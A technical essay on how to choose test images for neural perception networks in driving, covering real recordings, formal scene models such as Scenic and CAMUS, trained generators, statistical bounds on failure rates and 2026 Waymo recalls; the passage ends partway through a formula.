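# Choosing Test Inputs for Perception Networks: Real Images, Formal Input Models and Trained Image Generators

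## What a test input for a perception network has to do

A perception network is a neural network that maps sensor data, usually camera images, to a description of the scene or directly to a command. In a self-driving car, it marks the lanes, finds other road users and gives each one a class and a position. The network learns to do this from labelled examples instead of being programmed, so developers can tell almost nothing from its code about what it will do with a new image. Most of the evidence that it is safe enough to use therefore comes from running it on test inputs and checking its outputs.

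Testers can record real images, write a model of the scenes the network may encounter and render images from it, or train a second network on existing images to produce new ones. The choice affects what a test result means. A failure may not matter if the image could never occur, and passing ten thousand images shows little if they all resemble each other.

### A pedestrian detector for emergency braking

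A car might have a forward-facing camera and a network that detects pedestrians in its images. When the network detects a pedestrian in the car's path, the car brakes without waiting for the driver. Its makers intend it for city streets by day and night, dry and wet. Those stated conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). The car industry's usual definition of an ODD comes from the standard SAE J3016. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that this definition includes limits on environment, geography and time of day.

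Night is harder than day in this domain. A US safety standard, FMVSS No. 127, will require new cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed extending large carmakers' deadline to comply by two years, to September 2031. Preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars had shown problems at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

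*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler system of this kind, with all its documentation public. The system is an emergency-braking demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, on country roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian in view. Its radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a detection network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network checks that the image is not too unlike the training data. If both checks pass, the car brakes.

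The SMIRK team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and ghost braking, where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. A missed pedestrian is likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it. The test set therefore needs images with and without pedestrians. The limits for SMIRK were a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m and at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 m.

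### Why nobody can write down the inputs

Ordinary software can reject invalid inputs. For example, a square root function has a precondition and raises an error if a tester passes it a negative number. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that neural networks have no such preconditions. They accept any array of numbers with the right shape, so a network that classifies animals will return the name of an animal for a picture of a car.

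A network's input space is the set of all arrays it accepts. SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 × 480 pixels, and with three colour channels of 256 levels each, the number of possible images has about 2.6 million digits. Nearly all of them look like television static. The images a car's camera could record on the road occupy a tiny part of the space, and no one knows how to specify which images belong to it.

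No complete definition of "pedestrian" exists that would settle which images contain one, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes a woman in a wheelchair, although the car should certainly brake for her. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" gets closer to the intent, but then "person" has to be defined, for example to decide whether a figure on a billboard counts. A definition in formal logic has the same problem, because the concepts it uses are as hard to specify as the original one. If the condition for a pedestrian mentions legs, somebody has to define which pixels make up a leg.

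Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, put the problem into a single line. A formal safety requirement normally states that some property holds for every input in some set. For a perception network, they could only write:

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

Here x is an image, f is the network and Φ is the property its output should have. The first question mark stands for the set of relevant images, which nobody can characterise. The second is there because the property is unknown too. To check that the network found every pedestrian in x, a tester must know where the pedestrians in x are, and the pixels alone do not supply that. A program that could extract it without error would already have solved the original problem. (CAMUS gets around both gaps by quantifying over the settings of a simulator instead of over images.)

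This difficulty comes more from pixel inputs than from neural networks. Researchers were able to prove safety properties of a network that gives avoidance commands to aircraft because its inputs are meaningful quantities, such as the position of an intruding plane. Perception engineers don't have such inputs, and they recognize the difficulty. In the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one engineer described working with high-level metrics such as safety and comfort because precise specifications for a whole driving system are hard to write.

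### Three places to get images

To collect real images, testers drive through the ODD with the right camera and pay people to label the recordings. The main advantage is that the recordings can include things nobody thought to list, such as glare on wet tram rails. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, argue that people can describe an ODD only coarsely, in terms like weather, road layout and traffic, and that finer details have to enter the data without being specified. Recording in varied real conditions allows this better than a test track or synthetic data. But scenes that are rare in the world are also rare in the recordings. Wheelchair users appear less often than walkers, and months of driving may not include one child running out from behind a van on a wet night. Testers can extend a collection by brightening its images or adding noise, though the results stay close to the originals.

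With a formal input model, the testers first write a machine-readable definition of which scene descriptions are allowed. A renderer or camera model then turns each description into an image. A scene description is a list of attributes with values, such as light = night, road = wet, pedestrian distance = 12 m. Many different images fit the same description. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) suggest that the list for pedestrian detection might include pose, activity, clothing, lighting, how much of the person is hidden and how crowded the street is.

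SMIRK's data came from such a script. Pedestrians crossed from the left or the right at four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances, which makes 560 scenes, and walked along the road in another 56. Each scene was repeated with eight different figures, for a total of 4,928. The script relies on its writers' idea of a road and on the figures and objects available in the simulator. In this simulator every child was a boy and every road worker was a man. The non-pedestrian objects were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, though pyramids are rare in traffic. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of these negative examples among their main lessons.

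The remaining source is a trained generator, a model that has learned from images to produce new ones. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn to compress images into short vectors and decode them. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train the generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Diffusion models turn noise into an image step by step, and world models predict how a scene will continue. A VAE or GAN generates each image from a short vector in its latent space, so a tester can get a new image by choosing or adjusting a vector.

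A trained image generator learns what a street looks like from its training images, so no one has to describe it by hand. But the generator has little basis for correctly drawing anything those images leave out, such as a wet street at night. The tester also gives up some control, because a number in a latent vector rarely corresponds to a single property such as "distance to pedestrian".

### What makes an image usable as a test

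A network's failure on an image is meaningful only if the image is valid. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. The car picture is invalid for the animal classifier. A frame of static is invalid for the braking network, but an empty street is valid because a human can label it "no pedestrian".

A test input can be valid without being realistic. If a photograph of a dog is digitally altered until it no longer looks like a photograph, it is still a valid input for the animal classifier as long as it plainly shows a dog. Whether the classifier's failure on such an image matters depends on what the classifier is for.

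The image also has to match its label. When testers change or generate an image, they usually keep the label of the image they started from and assume that it still applies. A change is label-preserving if the original label does still apply. In one of Riccio and Tonella's experiments, a generator started from house numbers showing a 5 and produced an image that looked like a 1 to human assessors. A network that classifies that image as a 1 is right, but the test would record an error because the expected label is still 5.

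A test also needs an oracle, the testers' term for whatever decides whether the network's output is correct. For recorded images, the oracle is usually a box that a human annotator drew. For rendered images, it can be the scene description. If the description places a pedestrian 12 m ahead and the network reports one at 12.3 m, the network passes under SMIRK's rule, which tolerates an error of 50 cm.

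Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, or of regions of some space, that the test set as a whole exercises. The braking network's ODD has two kinds of light and two kinds of road surface, so there are four combinations. A test set that lacks only images of wet roads at night covers three of them, or 75%. This figure depends on which conditions somebody listed. Electric scooters were missing from many detection datasets because no one had foreseen them, and a test set could have reached full coverage without containing one.

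Testers who use synthetic images also need to consider fidelity, which is how closely an input matches real inputs for the same scene description. They can compare synthetic and real inputs by their pixels, the network's features (the intermediate values it computes), its output, or the effect on safety. These comparisons can give different results. For example, a renderer may get the reflections on a wet road wrong, making the pixels very different from those of a real image, while the network still finds the pedestrian in the right place.

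The reality gap is the difference between what testers observe on synthetic inputs and what they would observe on the corresponding real ones. It produces two kinds of mistake. If the network misses a rendered pedestrian because of an odd coat texture but would have detected the real one, the failure is a false alarm. If it detects every rendered pedestrian at night but misses real ones in headlight glare that the renderer left out, the test gives false confidence. A false alarm wastes engineering time, but false confidence is worse because the test results give engineers no reason to look for the failure.

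### Finding failures, estimating their rate, ruling them out

The best source of test images depends on the reason for testing. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, estimation and verification, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) covers mostly the same topics.

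Falsification is the search for failures. One valid, correctly labelled image on which the network misses a pedestrian is enough, however the tester obtained it. This favours sources that a search algorithm can steer, such as formal input models and trained generators. The failure gives developers something to fix but provides little information about how safe the system is. Sinha and colleagues observe that showing some failure exists is trivial in a setting as messy as city traffic. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), by Corso, Moss and colleagues, describes a more demanding version of the search that looks for the most likely failure.

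Estimation asks how often failures happen. In symbols, the tester wants

p = P₀(m(X) ≤ γ)

where X is a scene drawn from P₀, the distribution of scenes in use, m(X) is a safety margin such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, and γ is the margin below which the outcome counts as a failure. Now the proportions matter a great deal. Suppose the network misses 10% of pedestrians on wet nights and 1% otherwise. A test set made up half of wet nights gives a miss rate of 5.5%. If wet nights account for only 5% of the pedestrians the car meets, the true figure is 1.45%.

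Recorded images have an advantage here because a recording of ordinary use contains each kind of scene about as often as it occurs. With synthetic images, the tester has to get P₀ from somewhere else. Sinha and colleagues assume that P₀ is known, and they acknowledge that every failure they find is then inside the modelled domain by definition. But a good system fails on very few recorded scenes. If one scene in 100,000 leads to a failure, then 10,000 independent scenes will contain no failures about nine times out of ten.

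Verification aims to show that a kind of failure is absent under stated conditions, for instance that the network never misses an unobstructed adult within 20 m on a dry street by day. Passing tests cannot establish this unless they cover every possible case. Otherwise, verification requires a proof over a mathematically defined set of inputs. A folder of photographs defines only the set of those photographs. A formal input model defines a wider set, and so can a trained generator, which maps every vector in a known region to an image. The guarantee then holds for the images that the input model or generator can produce, and extending it to real streets requires further evidence.

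SMIRK's scenes illustrate the difference between thorough testing and proof. They cover a regular grid, and Borg and colleagues regard such a grid as a necessary starting point for a safety argument. But the pedestrians walk at exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, so any claim about how the network handles someone walking at 2.5 is a reasonable guess rather than a tested result.

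## Collecting and sizing a set of real images

The main argument for real test images is that an image recorded by the car's own camera, on a street where the car will drive, has no reality gap. If the network misses a pedestrian in that image, it has missed a real one. This argument holds only while the recording equipment matches the product's. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a different camera, or different processing of the same camera's output, changes the data that reaches the network.

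Some situations are rare or dangerous to photograph, and real images are expensive to label. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, give the example of a car that suddenly turns in front of a fast-moving one. Testers could wait a long time to record that, and staging it would be dangerous. Each image also needs a label, and high-quality annotation for one driving benchmark took more than 90 minutes of human work per image.

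### Deciding what to record, and where

Testers begin with the operational design domain (ODD), because it determines which images belong in the set. A description such as "city streets by day and night, wet and dry" doesn't settle whether to include footage from a tunnel, a car park or a street covered in slush. If the testers leave such cases open, they will argue about them after the network has failed on one, when they will be tempted to rule the image out.

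Next the testers decide where and when to record. A team that records from May to August around its own office will get dry roads, short nights and no winter coats. The testers can see this imbalance if they count their images by month, district and hour and compute a miss rate for each group, but not if they compute only an overall average.

The plan can follow the proportions of ordinary driving or include more of the difficult conditions. For the network that does much worse on wet nights, a proportional set gives the right overall miss rate but contains few images from wet nights. If the testers record half the set on wet nights, they measure the miss rate there much more precisely. They can still calculate the overall rate by weighting each group's miss rate by its real share of driving, but they need a trustworthy source for that share, such as weather records combined with traffic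 counts.

### Keeping the test streets out of training

At 30 km/h, a camera that takes 20 images a second moves about 40 cm between frames. If a team puts a random tenth of its frames in the test set, nearly every test image will have an almost identical neighbour in the training set, and the network can score well by memorising the street. Abrecht and colleagues call this leakage. They also describe a less obvious form, in which the images differ but come from the same area of a city.

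The remedy is to split the recordings by place and time instead of by frame. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes, assigns each city to a single split, so no city appears in both training and test data.

A team that suspects leakage can record for one more day in a district not yet used for training or testing. If the network misses 1% of pedestrians in the test set and 4% in the new district, either the test set was too similar to the training data or the new district is harder. Comparing images with similar light, weather and distances helps distinguish between these explanations.

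### Labelling and auditing the labels

Annotators then draw a box around every pedestrian. They need written rules for people behind bus windows, cyclists pushing their bikes and a pair of legs visible under a van door. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, put the annotation time per image at between a couple of minutes for boxes and 90 minutes for marking every pixel. Annotating 30,000 images takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each. At 90 minutes each, it takes 45,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work for one person.

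A wrong label can make a network look better or worse than it is. If the annotator misses a pedestrian, the test counts detecting her as an error and failing to detect her as a success. Abrecht and colleagues describe labelling errors as a known problem in public and private driving datasets. They think perfect labels are unattainable because people write the labelling rules and the right label depends on context.

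Label errors matter more when the testers want to demonstrate a lower failure rate. Suppose they want to claim at most one failure in 10,000 images. In a set of 30,000 images, a network at that limit would fail on about three, while a 1% label error rate would produce 300 wrong labels. The testers can remove most of the false failures with little work by rechecking every image where the network and the label disagree, but this won't catch pedestrians that both the network and the first annotator overlooked. To find those, a second annotator who has not seen the first labels has to relabel a random sample of the images that the network passed.

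### Freezing the set

After the audit, the testers fix the contents of the set, note which version of the ODD it belongs to and keep it away from the developers. Each score they report still gives the developers some information about the set. The developers keep the changes that raised the score and drop the others, so the network slowly adapts to the set. Abrecht and colleagues cite research on machine learning competitions, where the same thing happens with hidden test sets. The competitors may still pick the right model, but the score becomes an unreliable estimate of performance. When this happens, the score on the frozen set keeps improving while results on new recordings stay the same.

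A fixed set of images also becomes less representative of current conditions over time. Streets look different in another season, camera sensors degrade, and people change what they wear and ride. Testers therefore need to date the set and plan to replace it.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the network handles all n images correctly. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero. If the images are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

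(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test on n images would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So when a test produces no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and 30,000 images without a failure support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same bound for road testing. For 99.99% confidence, the bound is 9.2/n. A single failure among the n images raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

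The sample size n counts different things depending on the claim. Showing that SMIRK meets its limit of one false detection per thousand images would take about 3,000 independent images with no false detections. For a miss rate, n is the number of pedestrians, so images of empty streets don't increase it.

The bound is also weaker for any subset of the images. Suppose 5% of the 30,000 images show wet nights, the conditions the makers have most reason to worry about. That leaves 1,500 images and a bound of 0.2% for wet nights, which is twenty times the figure for the whole set.

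Reusing the set makes it more likely that some version of the network passes by chance, and testers can calculate by how much. Suppose developers submit 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Each version has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 images without a failure. If their results were independent, at least one would get through with a probability of 64%. To allow for 20 attempts, the testers can divide the 5% by 20, which changes 3/n to 6/n and doubles the number of images they need. This correction works only if the developers learn nothing except whether each version passed or failed. Once they have looked at the failed images and trained on similar ones, the set has become part of development.

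The formula assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the car's cameras will record in use, and it has no term for a mismatch. If the testers recorded only in summer and the car also drives in winter, 30,000 images processed without an error give a bound for summer only, and adding more summer images does not change that.

### Correcting for frames from the same clip

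Independence is the other assumption, and video breaks it. A network that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss him in the next. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and their correction works here too. If the set has n frames in clips of m frames each, and r is the correlation between failures on two frames of the same clip, the set is worth about

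n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent images. The denominator is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance of the measured failure rate.

A set of 300 clips with 100 frames each has 30,000 frames. If r = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the frames are equivalent to about 594 independent images. The upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

In this example each clip is worth about two images, and making the clips longer hardly changes that. If annotators labelled only 10 well-spaced frames per clip, and r stayed the same, the 3,000 labels would still be worth 545 images. The same 30,000 labels spread over 3,000 clips would be worth about 5,450. Money is therefore better spent on filming new streets and days than on labelling more frames of the same encounter.

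Choosing r is difficult. It describes failures, so testers cannot infer it from how similar the frames look, and a test without failures provides no data on it. They can estimate it from earlier versions of the network that did fail, or they can assume the worst case. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) assume the worst case in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, where a car approaches an obstacle and gets several chances to detect it. Because they know little about how the errors depend on each other, they give the car no credit for the extra chances. In the example with 300 clips, the worst case is r = 1, so each clip counts once and the bound is 1%.

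Clips can also resemble each other. If all 300 came from two rainy evenings in one district, even 300 would be too generous.

### How many images a better-than-human claim needs

Fatal accidents are so rare that testers need enormous amounts of data to compare an autonomous car's safety record with a human driver's. A RAND Corporation study found that these cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. According to Woodlief and colleagues, that would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years.

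Gottschalk and colleagues converted such distances into labelled images, starting from German traffic in 2019, when there were 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres.

| Step in the calculation | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Extra safety expected of a machine | 10 times | 100 times |
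| Share of the accepted risk allotted to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

The confidence factor follows from the mathematics, and the shorter distance per accident comes from traffic statistics. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that the rest are assumptions. Showing that a machine is only as safe as a human would take a tenth as many frames, and a claim about injuries instead of deaths would take roughly a hundredth. But the best case treats frames 10 m apart as independent, which seems optimistic because the same pedestrian can stay in view for 50 m.

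Even in the best case, labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. If labelling were free, the cars would still have to drive 15 billion km to record the frames. After a major change to the system, the recording and labelling would in principle have to be repeated. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that direct evidence of this kind is largely infeasible. They add that this has no bearing on whether automated cars are safer.

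Testers can reduce the burden by splitting the claim into two estimates, how often a hazard occurs and how often the system fails to handle it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give a deliberately simple example of a car that must brake for stationary objects on a straight road, with a target of less than one collision per 100,000 km. If traffic statistics show fewer than one such object per 100 km, the car meets the target as long as it fails to brake for fewer than one object in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,700 objects without a failure. This figure comes from the 3/n rule, slightly tightened because the two estimates share the 5% risk of error.

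Testing the claim directly would mean driving 300,000 km without a collision, and the car would meet up to 3,000 objects on the way. Testing on images involves about as many encounters, but nobody has to drive the empty kilometres between them, and the traffic statistics remain usable when the network changes. The objects in the test must still be typical of those on the road.

### Whether a second network reduces the burden

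Engineers often make systems safer by duplicating parts. Suppose the car has two networks, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and it brakes if either of them detects someone. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. The testers then need to show only the 1 in 1,000 for each network. In the best case of Gottschalk and colleagues, this cuts the requirement from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million. (The price is more ghost braking, since either network can now trigger it.)

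The saving depends almost entirely on independence. If p is the failure rate of each network and ρ the correlation between their failures, then for small p

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

With ρ = 0.6, the two networks in the example both miss about one pedestrian in 1,700, which is barely better than one network alone. Even ρ = 0.01 would raise the number of frames required back up to 37 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured ρ for pairs of small image classifiers and found values between 0.57 and 0.71 on handwritten letters and between 0.65 and 0.74 on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered ρ the most, from about 0.71 to 0.58 on the letters. An extra training objective could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual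 networks worse.

The exact figures may not apply to cars, because these were toy problems with error rates of roughly 10% and 30%, and because a camera and a radar differ much more than two networks given the same picture. The researchers imitated separate sensors by giving networks views of a three-dimensional digit from different sides. This lowered the correlation further, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. An engineer who believes that two particular systems fail independently would have to show that ρ is low enough, which takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

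Correlated errors also make it risky to label images with another network, even though doing so costs almost nothing. If that network tends to miss the same pedestrians as the network under test, the set will lack the labels that would have revealed those failures.

### Extending recordings by editing them

Testers can get more test images from a recorded set by editing the ones they have. The simplest edits alter the whole image, such as mirroring it or adding noise or fog. Fog does not change who is in the street, so the old label can stay, but a mirrored image needs its label mirrored too.

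Other tools search for the pixel changes most likely to cause a failure. DeepXplore gives the same image to several networks trained for the same task. It then adjusts the pixels step by step until one network disagrees with the others, favouring changes that activate neurons that earlier tests did not. Testers can restrict it to plausible changes, such as different brightness or small dark patches. The disagreement replaces the label as the oracle, so DeepXplore misses mistakes that the networks share, and the correlations above suggest that these are common. DLFuzz needs only one network. It makes very small changes to push the network away from its original answer, and assumes that the correct answer stays the same. With both tools, someone has to check that the edited image is still valid.

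Woodlief and colleagues edit the scene's content instead. Their tool cuts a car or a person out of one recorded image, pastes it into another, and makes the same change to the label. It starts from Cityscapes, where the label gives the class of every pixel, so the outline of each car is already known.

The tool pastes the object at the same pixel position it had in its original image, which keeps its size. It first checks that the vanishing points of the two images lie in the same quarter of the frame, so that the perspective roughly matches. The lower left corner of the object's bounding box must be on a road, and the object's median brightness must be within about 2% of that of the area it will cover.

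The edited images are not always believable. The tool adds no shadows, because the dataset does not record where the light comes from. In one image it put a car on top of a person walking a dog. The researchers trained a classifier to reject such images, but it only learned to tell edited images from originals and could not identify the implausible ones.

They generated 150,000 tests, split equally between added cars, added people and recoloured cars, and ran five leading perception networks on them. They measured how far each network's share of correctly classified pixels fell after the edit and ignored drops of less than one percentage point, since most edits cause a few errors at the edges of objects. The tests revealed significant errors in these networks and cost far less than labelling new images by hand.

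Such edits still stay close to the recordings. The street, weather and camera position come from the original image, and every pasted car was photographed by the same kind of camera. Woodlief and colleagues would like to test networks on crashed and overturned cars, but their tool cannot look up a crashed car to paste because Cityscapes has no label for one. The checks also limit variety, because a stricter match of perspective or lighting makes the images more believable but rejects more of the unusual combinations.

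For the same reason, edited images do little to tighten the 3/n bound, though they are useful for finding failures. The 150,000 tests came from 3,433 original images, or about 44 per image. Edits of the same image, like frames of one clip, share most of what could make the network fail. The tool's developers also chose the mix of edits, so it doesn't reflect how often each scene occurs.

### Waymo's recalls over floods and road works

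Recordings also depend on what the recorders happened to encounter. In 2026 Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, recalled its driving software because of how it handled flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, neither of which is unusual.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially untraversable water and drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The report's field for the cause is blank, but nothing in the account suggests that detection failed. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether its network reported the water.

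As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when those roads were likely to flood.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, mentions recognition in its account of construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The report attributes this to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how many of the seven cars, if any, had a perception problem. For the Phoenix cars, "did not recognize" describes the whole vehicle and does not identify which part failed.

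Of the 13 events that the report dates, 12 happened on two days. Like frames from one clip, they are not independent, and counting them as 13 separate failures would misrepresent how much they show about the system.

By 29 June all of Waymo's driverless cars had new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when in doubt. Closed lanes were a problem again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo had updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes on 6 November, three days before the last three incidents. Wilkins also quotes an official description of the fault, "improperly recognizing and failing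 to avoid" closed lanes, which again combines perception and response.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). California barred its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It was still working on a permanent fix in late November.

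## Describing the input space formally and sampling from it

A team with a formal input model can add a condition such as a flooded street or a closed ramp and render as many images of it as it wants, without waiting for one to occur. The model has three parts: a set S of allowed scene descriptions, a renderer g that turns a description s into an image g(s), and a rule for choosing s. The rule can be a probability distribution, a set of constraints or both. To make a test, the team draws an s, renders it and takes the label from s. Because the model lists the scene attributes, the team can also count which combinations of their values it has tried, which is the idea behind k-projection coverage.

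The rule for choosing s needs as much care as the list of attributes. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenic* that if testers place a dozen cars on a road completely at random, some face sideways or backwards and others overlap.

### Writing scenes as a program

Scenic is a programming language for such rules. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run produces one scene. If a program includes a car without further details, library defaults place it at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. Testers can override these defaults, for example by turning parked cars 10 to 20 degrees away from the kerb to produce badly parked ones.

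For the emergency-braking network, a short program might contain these instructions:

1. Put our car at a random point on a city street, facing along its lane.
2. Make it night in half of the scenes, and make the road wet in half.
3. Park a van at the right-hand kerb, 8 to 20 m ahead.
4. Pick one of 40 pedestrian figures and place it 5 to 50 m ahead and up to 6 m to the left or right, facing any way.
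5. Require the pedestrian to be in the camera's view.
6. In at least 30% of scenes, require the pedestrian to be within 2 m of the van.

Line 5 is a hard requirement, which every scene must meet. Scenic also has built-in hard requirements, for instance that objects must not overlap. Line 6 is a soft requirement. Scenic enforces it on a random 30% of scenes and ignores it on the rest, some of which meet it anyway. (The software has to make this choice once per finished scene. If it chose again after every rejected draw, and only 5% of random scenes met the condition, the final share would be about 7%.)

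Scenic finds acceptable scenes by rejection sampling. It draws random values for everything, checks the requirements, and starts again if one fails. Suppose the first draw puts a woman inside the van, and the second puts a man outside the camera's view, 6 m ahead and 5 m to the left. Scenic discards both. The third draw passes, giving a wet night with the van 8 m ahead and a boy 1.2 m tall beside it, 12 m ahead of the camera and 1.5 m to the right.

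The renderer now draws the street, the van and the boy as the camera would see them. If the camera has SMIRK's resolution of 752 × 480 pixels and sees 25° to either side, the boy is 81 pixels tall and centred on column 477. The label is computed from the same geometry.

In the 2019 version of Scenic, the visibility test depends only on distance and angle, so a boy hidden behind a van counts as visible. The image would be labeled as containing a pedestrian even though it shows only the van. Testers need a further check, such as counting how many pixels of the boy the renderer drew.

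Rejection sampling could run forever if no scene meets the requirements. Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable programs they tried needed at most a few hundred draws, which took a few seconds. Scenic first rules out places where an object cannot fit, such as a strip along the edge of the road that is too narrow for half a car. In some cases, this reduced the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

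Rejection also changes the distribution of scenes. Line 4 makes every distance from 5 to 50 m equally likely, but at 5 m the camera sees only 2.3 m to either side, so Scenic discards about 60% of the pedestrians placed there. Beyond 13 m it discards none for this reason. The finished set therefore has a smaller share of close pedestrians, whom the car has the least time to brake for, than a reader of line 4 would expect. Anyone estimating a failure rate has to use the distribution of the accepted scenes rather than the probabilities written in the program.

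### Testing a car detector in good and bad conditions

Fremont and colleagues tried Scenic on SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars, using the video game Grand Theft Auto V to render the images. They wrote general programs for scenes with one, two, three and four cars, all facing within 10° of the road's direction. The scenes used 13 car models and 14 types of weather. Each program produced 1,000 training images and 50 test images, for 4,000 and 200 in total. The researchers then fixed the time and weather to make two specialised test sets, one at noon in sunshine and one at midnight in rain.

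| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a car, and recall is the share of cars that it finds. Between sunny noon and rainy midnight, precision drops by 13 percentage points and recall by 1.5. The network still finds nearly all the cars but draws many more wrong boxes. If a pedestrian detector showed the same pattern, the vehicle would brake more often for people who aren't there, but the detector would miss hardly any more people.

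Fremont and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few rainy nights, because their default settings made rain rarer than sunshine. The two specialised sets differ in both light and weather, so comparing them doesn't show which one hurts performance. With an input model, separating the two effects would take only two more short programs, one to generate scenes at midnight in dry weather and one to generate scenes at noon in rain. All the images came from one game, so the experiment doesn't show whether such results hold on real streets.

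A second experiment started from an image of one car that the network had reported as three. The researchers wrote programs that kept most of the scene and varied the rest, and rendered 150 images from each program. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision from 33% to 80%, while changing the background raised it only to 51%. After further rounds, they concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the error.

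They then replaced 400 of the training images with images of cars close to the camera. Precision on a general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, and recall fell by about one point. When they used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image instead, precision fell to 78.7%. The edited copies all show the same car in the same street, whereas a program can generate images that keep the suspected cause of the failure and vary everything else.

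Input models also have bugs. The game provides no map, so the researchers derived one from an overhead picture of the game world. Errors in that map put some cars on pavements and central reservations, and those images had to be removed by hand.

In an extended paper, also called *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added moving road users and suggested writing the whole operational design domain (ODD) as one broad program, then searching it for failures. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) generates scenes inside the car, varying the objects in the cabin, the driver's pose and the vehicle model. One company engineer with more than 20 years' experience judged these scenes more realistic than existing synthetic interiors.

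### Making the simulator part of the requirement

Sampling gives evidence about the scenes that testers happened to draw. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use S to state a requirement for all of them. In CAMUS they replace the question marks in their formula, which stood for the relevant images and the property to check, by writing the simulator into it:

∀s ∈ S, Φ(s, p(g(s)))

Here p is the perception network. "All pedestrians" now has a definition, because a pedestrian is whatever g draws when s contains one. The property Φ can compare the network's output with s, which gives the number of pedestrians and their positions. In the strictest version the network must recover the whole of s from the image. A more practical version allows a tolerance ε:

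‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

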